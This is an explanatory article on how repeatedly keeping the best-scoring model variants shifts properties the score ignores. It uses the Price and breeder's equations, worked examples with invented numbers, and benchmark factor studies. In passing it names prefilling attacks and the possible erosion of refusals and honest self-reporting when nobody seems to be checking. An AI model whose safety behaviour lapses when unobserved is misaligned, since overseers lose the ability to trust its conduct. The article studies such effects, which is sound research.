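# How Repeated Selection on a Narrow Score Affects the Model Properties It Does Not Measure

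## How models are selected and what selection leaves unscored

In machine learning, model selection is the practice of making several versions of a model, measuring each one and keeping the version that measures best. Developers do this at almost every stage of building a language model, and they often build the next version on top of the one they kept. A farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk may also change the herd's fertility or temper without selecting for either. Similarly, a developer who keeps only the models with the best mathematics results may change how well the models write or how readily they refuse a dangerous request.

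The score is the measurement a developer uses to decide which models to keep or discard. An unscored property is any model property that plays no part in that decision.

### Checkpoints, seeds and populations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and a single training run can produce many. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released runs of small language models with 154 checkpoints each: one from before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

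A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. In PolyPythias, it determines a model's initial weights and how the training text is grouped into batches, so two runs with the same code, data and settings but different seeds produce different models. The collection covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Models that differ only in their seed are sibling variants, as are models that share a starting point and budget but differ in their settings, their stopping point or some random change to their weights.

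A population is a set of models that a developer scores against one another. A round is one cycle of producing variants, scoring them and choosing which to build on, like a generation in biology. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes adapting a speech recogniser to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, calls a chain of such rounds a "checkpoint lineage". Each stage starts from the weights of the model selected at the previous stage, so version 7 continues from version 6.

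### Where selection happens

The simplest case is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint from a single run that does best on held-out data, even if training went on after it. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) reports scores every 25 iterations up to iteration 125. Checkpoint 100 led on five measures, and the team chose it before opening the separate data for the final test. The choice can be less reliable, as in *TrialJev* (2026), which matches patients to clinical trials. Its development set had 15 patients, and in one run the loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) swung between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint. In several runs the loss also rose after step 400 while accuracy stayed about level, so selecting by accuracy might well have led to a different model.

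Developers also choose among whole runs. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, compares seeds for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Five seeds of the 8-billion-weight model averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 across the evaluations. Three seeds of the 70-billion-weight model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, and the team kept the best run at each size. Drawing n candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one is called best-of-n selection. Its effect grows with the number of draws. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many seeds scored substantially higher than expected from a single run. Developers select training settings the same way. The *Olmo 3* (2025) team varied the learning rate and the amount of data, picked candidates on its evaluation suite, and then inspected each checkpoint's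 behaviour in what it calls "vibe-tests".

Developers also have to choose a checkpoint when a model moves from one stage of training to the next. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) tries to identify which fine-tuned checkpoint should be the starting point for reinforcement learning, the training that rewards a model for good answers. The checkpoint should have learned to use tools without absorbing too much of the noise in the examples.

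Merging combines the weights of several models into one, most simply by averaging them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a merge recipe as the choice of which models to combine, in what proportions at each layer, and whether any layers are reordered or repeated. Developers can search over recipes by scoring the merged models. One such search ran to 1,000 trials, and *Model Merging* (2026) identifies scoring as the main bottleneck. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) repeatedly pairs models at random, merges each pair into one offspring, and replaces a member of the population with the offspring if the offspring scores higher. *EvoGM* (2026) uses the best merged models as parents for the next round.

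Merging alone is not selection, however. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) follows a population of language models through six generations of inheritance and merging in which no lineage dropped out. Such a population can change a good deal even when a model's score has no effect on how many descendants it leaves.

Population-based training selects among models during training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many models in parallel and compared their scores at intervals. When a model lagged, the algorithm replaced its weights and settings with those of a better one, changed the copied settings at random, and continued training.

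Selection can also act on agents, meaning language models together with the code that gives them tools and instructions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the language model frozen and had a coding agent rewrite the code around it. Each new agent took a coding benchmark and joined an archive if it could still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its score and fell with the number of working offspring it already had, but never reached zero. Over 80 iterations, performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%.

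Later systems changed the selection rule. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and let an agent revise its own rules for which candidate programs become parents and which survive, while the official score stayed fixed.

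Release is the last selection point. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports settling on one late checkpoint, testing 22 merges against it on the same benchmarks, and keeping the checkpoint. The model with the best score is not always the one released. For Dholuo, the Kenyan speech project deployed the final model of its run, which had an error rate of 0.33949 on the validation data, although an earlier checkpoint had reached 0.33944.

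### Selection and gradient training

Gradient training calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. In selection, the developer ranks finished variants and discards most of them, without changing the winner's weights.

Selection requires only a final number, which may come from an exam, a translation measure or a panel of human judges, whereas a gradient requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights. Jaderberg and colleagues say that in their own method the selection score need not have a gradient and need not match the training loss, though the two "ought to be correlated".

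Real pipelines use both gradient descent and selection, mainly because gradient descent makes fast progress, but usually on a stand-in for what the developer wants. Gradient descent also doesn't by itself determine which learning rate to use or when to stop. Selection works directly on the measure of interest, but it requires training several models and discarding most of them. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of work: choose a design and settings, train one or more models, pick the best checkpoints, and only then apply finishing steps such as averaging.

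Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, also separates the two processes in theory. Training on the next word acts within one model. He requires heredity, variation and selection together for selection to act on lineages of models. A developer supplies the heredity by starting each new variant from the previous winner's weights. Picking the best of ten models is selection, but it doesn't start a lineage if the developer never builds on that model.

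Evolution strategies (ES) fall between selection and gradient training. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune models with billions of weights. In each iteration the algorithm makes N copies of the current model and adds a different pattern of small random noise to the weights of each copy. Every copy then answers the test questions, always taking its likeliest next word, so that differences in score come from the weights and not from luck in the wording. The algorithm rescales the N scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and updates the model:

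$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here θ stands for the weights, ε for a copy's noise, Z for its rescaled score and α for the step size. Z determines how far the model moves towards or away from each copy's noise, and is +1 for a copy one standard deviation above the average score and −1 for a copy equally far below. The new model combines the noise from all the copies instead of keeping any single copy. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies, where earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more, although *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that training a model from scratch takes large populations. Because ES computes no gradient, the score can be almost anything. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES because its reward depends on how the model's answer to a question relates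 to its separate answer about that answer.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a gradient method that trains one model by comparing its answers with each other. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the DeepSeekMath run, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A gradient step then makes the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. GRPO also limits how much credit one update can earn by changing a word's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

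### What the score can leave out

Whether a property is unscored depends on the selection rule. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) picks a checkpoint for operations research partly on whether it has kept its general abilities, so those abilities are part of the score. *Tulu 3* compared models trained on the preferences of different AI judges by averaging twelve results, one of which was for safety. A rule based only on mathematics would leave both general abilities and safety unscored.

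The most obvious things a narrow score omits are other skills, including abilities that appear only after more training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave two checkpoints from one run the same mathematics training, then tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. One scored 36.3% and the other 29.8%. The paper also tested robustness, the ability to keep behaving well under unusual or hostile input. It used prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there.

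Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. Accuracy does not measure calibration. Ranjan and colleagues describe temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant. This changes the probabilities but not the predicted answer. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy while one is badly overconfident, which is why *TrialJev* reports calibration error alongside accuracy.

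Later trainability is how much a model gains from further training. *No Second Run* (2026) calls a version of it "learning aptitude" and measures it by fine-tuning different models on the same data and estimating how much data each needs to reach a target score. Trainability matters more the longer a lineage runs, because each selected model is the starting point for the next.

Fairness concerns whether a model treats groups of people differently. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked gender bias across their seeds with three benchmarks and found large variation, which they attributed more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models. An unscored property can therefore be hard to track even when a team tries. Safety-related behaviour covers refusing harmful requests, reporting honestly on one's own actions, and staying within the limits a user has set, all even when nobody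 seems to be checking.

### Three rounds of an invented example

Suppose a team has a model that scores 60.0 on a mathematics test. It fine-tunes ten variants, each with a different seed, keeps the highest-scoring one, and makes it the parent of the next ten. Fine-tuning adds one point on average, and the ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar spread of 0.4 to 0.8 points across five seeds on a test of tool use.

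The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 0.9 points. In the first round, the variants average 61.0 and the winner scores 61.9. If all of its lead is real and passes to its offspring, the second ten average 62.9 and their winner scores 63.8. The third ten average 64.8, and the team's final model scores 65.7. Gradient training contributed 3.0 of the 5.7 points gained, and selection contributed 2.7.

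Some of each lead will be luck. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real, lasting differences between models. If the reliability is one half, the second ten would average about 62.5, because only half of the first winner's lead carries over.

By the end, the team has trained thirty models and kept three. The final model inherits its unscored properties, such as its calibration and which requests it refuses, through those three winners. Some of the change in these properties comes from the fine-tuning that all the variants went through, and some comes from which variant happened to win, but the team measured neither effect.

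Researchers hold three views of what the team would have found if it had measured the unscored properties. One is that most of them improve along with the score, because much of what makes a model better at one task makes it better at others. Another is that selection damages them, because the changes that raise the score do so by weakening whatever it omits. The third is that they rise or fall by chance, depending on which few models become parents.

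## The equations for change in an unselected property

In the early 1970s, George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, published an equation that separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of picking a winner, neither of which the invented team measured.

### The Price equation

Take a set of N models and an unscored property y, which can be anything with a number attached, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Model i has the value y_i and leaves w_i offspring in the next round. Its offspring average y_i + Δy_i, so Δy_i is the change from parent to offspring. A model with many offspring counts for more in the next round's average, which is therefore

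$$\bar{y}' = \frac{1}{N\bar{w}}\sum_i w_i\,(y_i + \Delta y_i) = \frac{E(wy)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta y)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here E means an average over the N models, and a bar marks the average of w or y. To get the change, subtract the old average. By definition, E(wy) minus w̄ȳ is the covariance of w and y, which is positive when models with more offspring tend to have higher y. The result is the Price equation:

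$$\Delta\bar{y} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,y)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta y)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance term is the part of the change due to selection. The other term, the transmission change, is the average change from parent to offspring. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Steven Frank (2012) stresses that this second term includes everything the covariance leaves out, even the effects of a lightning strike. In a lineage of models, it would include side effects of fine-tuning and the effects of any change in the training data between rounds.

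When a single winner is the parent of the whole next round, the covariance term is the winner's y minus the average y of all the variants in its round. Suppose ten variants refuse 90% of harmful requests on average, the winner refuses 92%, and its ten offspring average 89%. Selection added 2 points and transmission removed 3, so the average fell by 1 point. A team that compared only the two averages would see this small loss and miss that its choice of winner had helped.

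The covariance is calculated from the models that existed in the round, so it includes the effects of chance. The winner might refuse more because whatever raised its score also raised its refusals, or it might refuse more by chance. The average of the covariance term over many repetitions of the round is the correlated response, the change in y that occurs because y varies together with the score. Drift is the scatter of the individual repetitions around that average.

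In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, Frank (2017) derives the same split from the rule for the change in a product. A population average is a sum of shares multiplied by values, so it changes when the shares or the values change. He also notes that relative fitness, a member's number of offspring divided by the population average, always averages one. One lineage can therefore gain share only if others lose it, and selection works the same way among ten poor models as among ten good ones.

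The equations also cover merging. In the 2012 paper, Frank allows a descendant to have several ancestors and assigns each a fraction of it, so an equal merge of two models counts as half an offspring for each. A model that a team brings in from outside has no ancestor in the set. For this case, Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a term equal to the newcomers' share of the population times the difference between their average and the old average.

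The same total change can also be split another way:

$$\Delta\bar{y} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,y')}{\bar{w}} + E(\Delta y)$$

Here y′ is the average among a model's offspring, and the last term, E(Δy), counts every possible parent equally, chosen or not. Frank gives the example of very sick animals that never reproduce but would pass on a strong bias if they did. Their bias moves E(Δy) away from zero even though it affects no actual offspring. A checkpoint that collapsed in training would have the same effect on a developer's estimate of E(Δy). The two versions agree if fine-tuning shifts the offspring of every parent by the same amount, which the calculations below assume.

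### Frank's extension to learning algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, carries the equation over from populations to learning algorithms in general. He writes the change in a model's parameters, θ, as

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The force, f, is how steeply performance rises with each parameter. The metric, M, rescales the step. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the parameters, so the average moves furthest in directions where the members differ most. The bias, b, covers changes from other sources, such as momentum, which keeps a model moving in the direction of its earlier steps. The noise, ξ, has an average of zero.

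Frank obtains Mf from the covariance term of the Price equation by fitting offspring number as a linear function of the parameters. The bias comes from the transmission term, and he adds the noise separately. The law is a way of matching the parts of one algorithm to those of another. Frank states that it is "not an empirical hypothesis", so no training run could confirm or refute it.

The same algebra works for measured traits in place of weights, and there it shows how selection reaches an unscored property. In the 2012 paper Frank lets fitness depend on two traits at once. If one is the score, s, and the other is y, then

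$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{y} = \beta_{s}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,y) + \beta_{y}\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

where each β is the slope of offspring number on one trait with the other held fixed, and transmission is left aside. If y plays no part in the decision to keep a model, its slope is zero. Selection then changes y only as far as y varies together with the score among the models on offer.

Gradient descent fits the same scheme. Its metric is simply the step size, η, applied equally to every weight. An unscored property still moves, because the same weights affect it and the quantity U that training improves. For a small step,

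$$\Delta y \approx \eta\,\nabla y\cdot\nabla U$$

The product on the right is positive when the weight changes that raise U also tend to raise y. If siblings differ by small random weight changes, as in evolution strategies, the covariance between U and y across them is proportional to the same product. So if both methods improve the same quantity in small steps, they should cause much the same correlated response. Any differences would have to come from noise, longer steps, or a training loss that differs from the score.

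Frank also distinguishes heritable learning, in which a model passes on its trained weights, from nonheritable learning, in which it passes on only what it started with. He gives population-based training as an example of heritable learning, since it copies a stronger model's trained weights over a weaker one's. The side effects of training pass to the next round with the weights and add up. A developer who tries many learning rates, keeps the best one and retrains from the same base model is using nonheritable learning, so each round discards the side effects along with the trained weights.

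Nonheritable selection can instead favour models that learn well. Frank describes a simplified version of a simulation by Hinton and Nowlan, in which each individual is a string of 20 bits and only one string counts as a success. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it. Each string can try random changes during its life but passes on only its original bits. Strings that start closer to the target find it more often and leave more copies, so selection improves the starting points even though nothing learned is inherited. This kind of selection rewards later trainability, which a test of finished models does not score.

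### The breeder's equation and correlated response

Animal breeders predict the result of selection with a much older formula, the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on.

Frank derives it from the Price equation by splitting each parent's measured value into a part that it transmits and a remainder that it doesn't. Offspring inherit only the transmitted part, so the change from parent to offspring is minus the remainder. The remainder, which includes the parent's luck, therefore appears in the covariance term with a plus sign and in the transmission term with a minus sign, and cancels out.

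For models, the reliability of the score takes the place of heritability. In the example of the hypothetical team, the reliability was one half, so the second ten models kept only half of the first winner's lead. We should therefore expect some of the fall in score from a winner to its offspring even when the training does no harm.

Breeders also predict what happens to traits they did not select. *Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits*, a study of beef cattle, calculates how selection on methane emissions would change the animals' feeding, feed efficiency and growth. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* uses the formula in its simplest form, with every trait in genetic standard deviations:

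$$\text{correlated response} = i \times \text{accuracy} \times r_g$$

Here i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average on the selected trait. Accuracy is the correlation between an animal's predicted and true genetic value, and the methane study uses the square root of heritability for it. The genetic correlation, r_g, measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females*, another cattle study, gives the response in standard deviations of the trait as measured, so its equation also multiplies by the square root of the second trait's heritability.

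Noise also makes correlations look weaker than they are. *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, on breeding a perennial wheatgrass, gives the observed correlation between two traits as the genetic correlation multiplied by the square roots of both heritabilities. If two properties of a model have a real correlation of 0.3 and each test has a reliability of one half, the observed correlation will be 0.15 on average. This assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If the same AI judge grades both, shared errors can create a correlation where none exists.

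The wheatgrass study also compares selecting directly on a trait with selecting on a correlated one. Suppose a safety test has a reliability of 0.4, and a second test has a reliability of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.8 with safety. At equal intensity, selecting on the second test would improve safety about 1.2 times as fast as selecting on the safety test, because so much of the safety test's ranking is due to chance.

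### The formula for best-of-n

When a developer keeps the best of n sibling variants, the expected change in y from selection is

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\sigma_y} = r \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}} \times E[\max \text{ of } n \text{ normals}]$$

where σ_y is the standard deviation of y among the siblings and r is the correlation between y and the real quality behind the score. The last factor is the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve, on average, and it tells how far the winner's measured score lies above the mean. Multiplying by the square root of the reliability turns this into a lead in real quality. Multiplying by r turns that into a lead in y. The square root appears because the formula counts in standard deviations of real quality, which are smaller than those of the noisy score.

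The expected maximum is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000, so training a hundred times as many variants only about doubles the expected change in y. Breeders use slightly higher values for the same proportion kept because their values suit a large pool, and the best of ten candidates is on average a little less extreme than the top tenth of thousands. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* uses an intensity of 1.76 when breeders keep the top tenth and 2.06 when they keep the top twentieth.

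### An illustration over twenty rounds

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. A team trains ten variants a round, keeps one, and starts the next ten from it. Training creates the same amount of new variation each round. The score has a reliability of 0.5, and y has a correlation of 0.05 with real quality. Fine-tuning lowers y by 0.1 standard deviations a round, regardless of which variant the team kept.

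Selection adds 0.05 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 0.054, in each round, and transmission subtracts 0.1. So y is expected to fall by about 0.046 standard deviations a round, or about 0.9 after twenty rounds, even though its correlation with the score stays positive.

If the correlation is 0.3, selection raises y by about 0.33 a round, and the loss in transmission reduces the net gain to about 0.23. The gain and the loss cancel out at a correlation of about 0.09. The table gives the expected net change for larger pools, with everything else the same.

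| Variants per round | Per round, r = 0.05 | After 20 rounds, r = 0.05 | Per round, r = 0.3 | After 20 rounds, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.046 | −0.9 | +0.23 | +4.5 |
| 100 | −0.011 | −0.2 | +0.43 | +8.6 |
| 1,000 | +0.015 | +0.3 | +0.59 | +11.8 |

With the weak correlation, the team would have to train 20,000 models instead of 200 to turn the loss into a slight gain. A perfectly reliable score would also help, but with ten variants a round it would only halve the loss, to about 0.5 standard deviations. Reducing how much each round of fine-tuning lowers the unselected property looks like a better use of effort in this case.

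### How far repeated lineages spread apart

These are averages, and a single lineage can end up far from them. Suppose many teams run the same twenty rounds with different seeds. When r is 0.05, a variant's score barely predicts its y, so the winner's y is close to a random draw from its siblings. On average it lies 0.054 standard deviations above their mean, but it varies from team to team by about 1 standard deviation.

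The variances of independent steps add, so twenty rounds with one parent each give a variance of about 20. The standard deviation between lineages is therefore √20, or about 4.5, which is five times the expected fall of 0.9. About 42% of the teams would finish with a higher y than they started with, and some of the others would lose far more than 0.9.

The expected change grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the spread among lineages grows with the square root of that number, so the expected change eventually becomes larger than the spread. At a net change of −0.046 a round, the expected change takes about 480 rounds to match the spread in size. At +0.23 a round, it takes about 20 rounds, and about 15% of lineages would still be lower at that point than when they began.

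A team would need around a hundred repeated lineages to detect the average fall of 0.9 from start and end points alone. With the Price equation, it can use fewer lineages by measuring y in every variant, not only the winners, and comparing each parent with the average of its ten offspring. Over twenty rounds of one lineage, this estimates the transmission change with a standard error of about 0.07, assuming the test of y adds little noise. That error is still large relative to a true value of −0.1, but more lineages or more variants would reduce it.

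Averaging several parents reduces drift. If the team merges k winners whose deviations in y are independent, the average deviation has a variance of 1/k, and the spread between lineages shrinks by a factor of √k. Four parents would reduce it from 4.5 to about 2.2. This comparison assumes equal selection strength, meaning that the parents lead their siblings by as much on average as a single winner would. Taking the best four of ten would weaken selection, but taking the best four of about thirty would match the best one of ten.

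Other ways of combining models need different calculations. Evolution strategies, which use every copy's noise, have their own random-walk formula. Population geneticists use the Wright–Fisher model when parents stay separate.

### What the forecast assumes

The Price equation needs no assumptions about models because it is an identity that holds for any two sets of numbers with parents matched to offspring. Frank quotes critics who object to this. Nowak and Highfield call the equation a tautology that can fool people into thinking they have built a model, and van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one more goal than the opponent.

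Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology, and says he called it one in 1995. He thinks it is useful for the separation it makes, and that any prediction requires further assumptions. The equation covers one step. Calculating a second step requires knowing how many offspring each of the new models will leave and how those offspring will differ from their parents, and the first step doesn't provide this information.

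The twenty-round forecast fills that gap with assumptions that may fail. It assumes that the score, the real quality and y are normally distributed and rise together linearly. This matters most when n is very large, because the winner then comes from the far tail, where the linear relationship is least certain to hold.

The forecast also assumes additivity, so that a change in round 18 adds as much to the property as the same change in round 3. This can't hold indefinitely for any property. A model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests has little room to rise, so the gain of nearly twelve standard deviations in the table should not be taken literally. For merged parents, additivity also means that the merged model's y equals the average of its parents' values, which averaging their weights doesn't guarantee.

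The correlation, the variation among siblings and the reliability must also stay constant. In his 2025 paper, Frank notes that strong selection in biological populations uses up variation in the favoured direction, and that mutation may take a long time to restore it. He describes CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts its random changes to the shape of the problem, as deliberately keeping enough variation. A developer who starts each variant from a new seed also gets fresh variation, but it may shrink as scores approach their ceiling. If the variance of the real differences between siblings halves while the test noise stays the same, a reliability of 0.5 falls to 0.33.

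### Where the three views disagree

Each view of what happens to unscored properties is a claim about the sizes of these terms. The view that most unscored properties improve requires r to be positive for most of them, and large enough for selection to outweigh any loss in transmission. With ten variants and the other numbers in the illustration, r must be above 0.09. This view is easier to defend if fine-tuning itself improves other properties, because the transmission change is then positive too.

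Either the selection term or the transmission term can lower y. Stronger selection makes the loss worse if r is negative, but reduces it if r is positive and the loss comes from transmission, as in the table. Even when the same change raises the score and lowers y, the score and y aren't always negatively correlated among siblings. If all the variants go through the same training and lose the same amount of y from it, this trade-off appears in the transmission term and may not be detectable in the siblings' scores.

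On the view that unscored properties are left to chance, both expected terms are small compared with the spread between lineages. Some repeated lineages should then finish above their starting value and others below it, and averaging more parents should bring their final values closer together. A consistent fall across many lineages would be evidence against this view.

Distinguishing these claims requires more models than most teams train in a round. With ten siblings, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.33, which is too large to distinguish r = 0.05, where y fell in the illustration, from r = 0.3, where it rose. With a hundred siblings, the standard error is about 0.1.

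## The view that selection on one score improves much else

Some differences between models affect nearly everything they do. A model trained on more text, or with a more suitable learning rate, tends to be better at mathematics, translation and programming. If differences like these determine which model gets the best mathematics score, that model will usually be good at translation too. The view that selection improves most unscored properties depends on these shared causes, which make r positive in the formula for best-of-n.

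### The general factor of benchmark scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single quantity, general intelligence or g, to explain this. Researchers now apply the same analysis to language models' benchmark scores.

The simplest version is principal component analysis. The analyst rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then looks for the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same positive correlation, c, its share of the total variance is

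$$\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}$$

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the scores of 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, each configuration being a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. If every pair of benchmarks had that correlation, the first principal component would explain 81% of the variance, and if the benchmarks were unrelated, it would explain 1/12, or about 8%. It explained 79.4%.

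Principal components mix what the benchmarks share with what is peculiar to each one, including its noise. Factor analysis separates the two. In its one-factor form, the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j is

$$z_{ij} = \ell_j\,g_i + e_{ij}$$

g is the model's general level, the loading ℓ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that level, and e is everything else. If the e terms are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst picks the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations, and adds more factors if one factor can't reproduce them. Parallel analysis, a common stopping rule, keeps a factor only if it is larger than its counterpart in random data of the same shape, and it kept one factor on Zhu's data.

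The size of the general factor depends on which models and benchmarks are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites 66% from Ilić and Gignac's earlier study of 591 models. He puts the usual share in human testing at 40–60%. The lowest figure for language models is in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the first component explains about half the variance. Its benchmarks are more varied, including tests of video understanding and computer use, and the analysis estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

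The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the one-factor idea to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability of 1.60 predicts a WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 predicts 93%. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those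 with more than 40.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

The equation had already been fitted to the scores it predicted. Zhu ran a stricter test that is also closer to the question of unscored properties. He hid each of four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use in turn, and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Among models he had left out of the fitting, the plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%.

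A figure of 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. If the correlation were that high among sibling variants, selection in the twenty-round illustration would raise an unscored skill by about 0.96 standard deviations per round, nearly ten times the assumed loss in transmission.

But an average of eleven benchmarks is a broad score, and three of the eleven also tested professional work or tool use. The correlation between individual benchmarks is a better guide for a single narrow score. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with time horizons, which measure how long a person needs for the tasks a model can complete at a given success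 rate. The estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while a typical single benchmark explained 62%.

These test batteries measure almost nothing but skills. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) notes that the tasks in his study do not assess safety, and refusals or honesty may follow the general factor less closely than skills do.

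### Why the factor exists

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each must be improved separately. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on all of them.

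Selecting on a single score improves much else only in the deep world. In the contingent world, scores correlate because of developers' budgets and priorities, which are the same for ten variants from one team. Choosing the variant that is best at mathematics would then do little to improve translation.

The second component in Epoch's analysis gives some support to the contingent account. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks and weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile, and the five models at its agentic end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" and reads it as a sign of what Anthropic chose to work on, though the component is only borderline significant. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the same pattern with a different method, but the gap in mathematics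 may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come within one point of their general index in that subject.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is already weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among models released since September 2024. The last group has only four models, and Krakauer says he can't confirm the change statistically. In Zhu's leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, which covers far more models on a different set of tests, the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. That is hard to reconcile with a rapid decline in the general factor.

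### Earlier results from computer vision

Years before this question arose for language models, image recognition researchers chose network designs by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and hoped that the better designs would also be better at other visual tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other image datasets in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*. When they froze each network and trained only a new classifier on its output, ImageNet accuracy correlated with accuracy on the other datasets at 0.99. When they continued training the whole network, the correlation was 0.96.

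In the same paper, several common forms of regularisation, which are adjustments to training that discourage overfitting, slightly raised ImageNet accuracy but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. A developer who used ImageNet accuracy to choose among training recipes for one design could therefore easily have picked the worse features. *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-world Datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) later narrowed the main result. It used datasets collected for practical purposes, such as sorting camera-trap photographs, and on several of them the more accurate ImageNet models brought no consistent gain.

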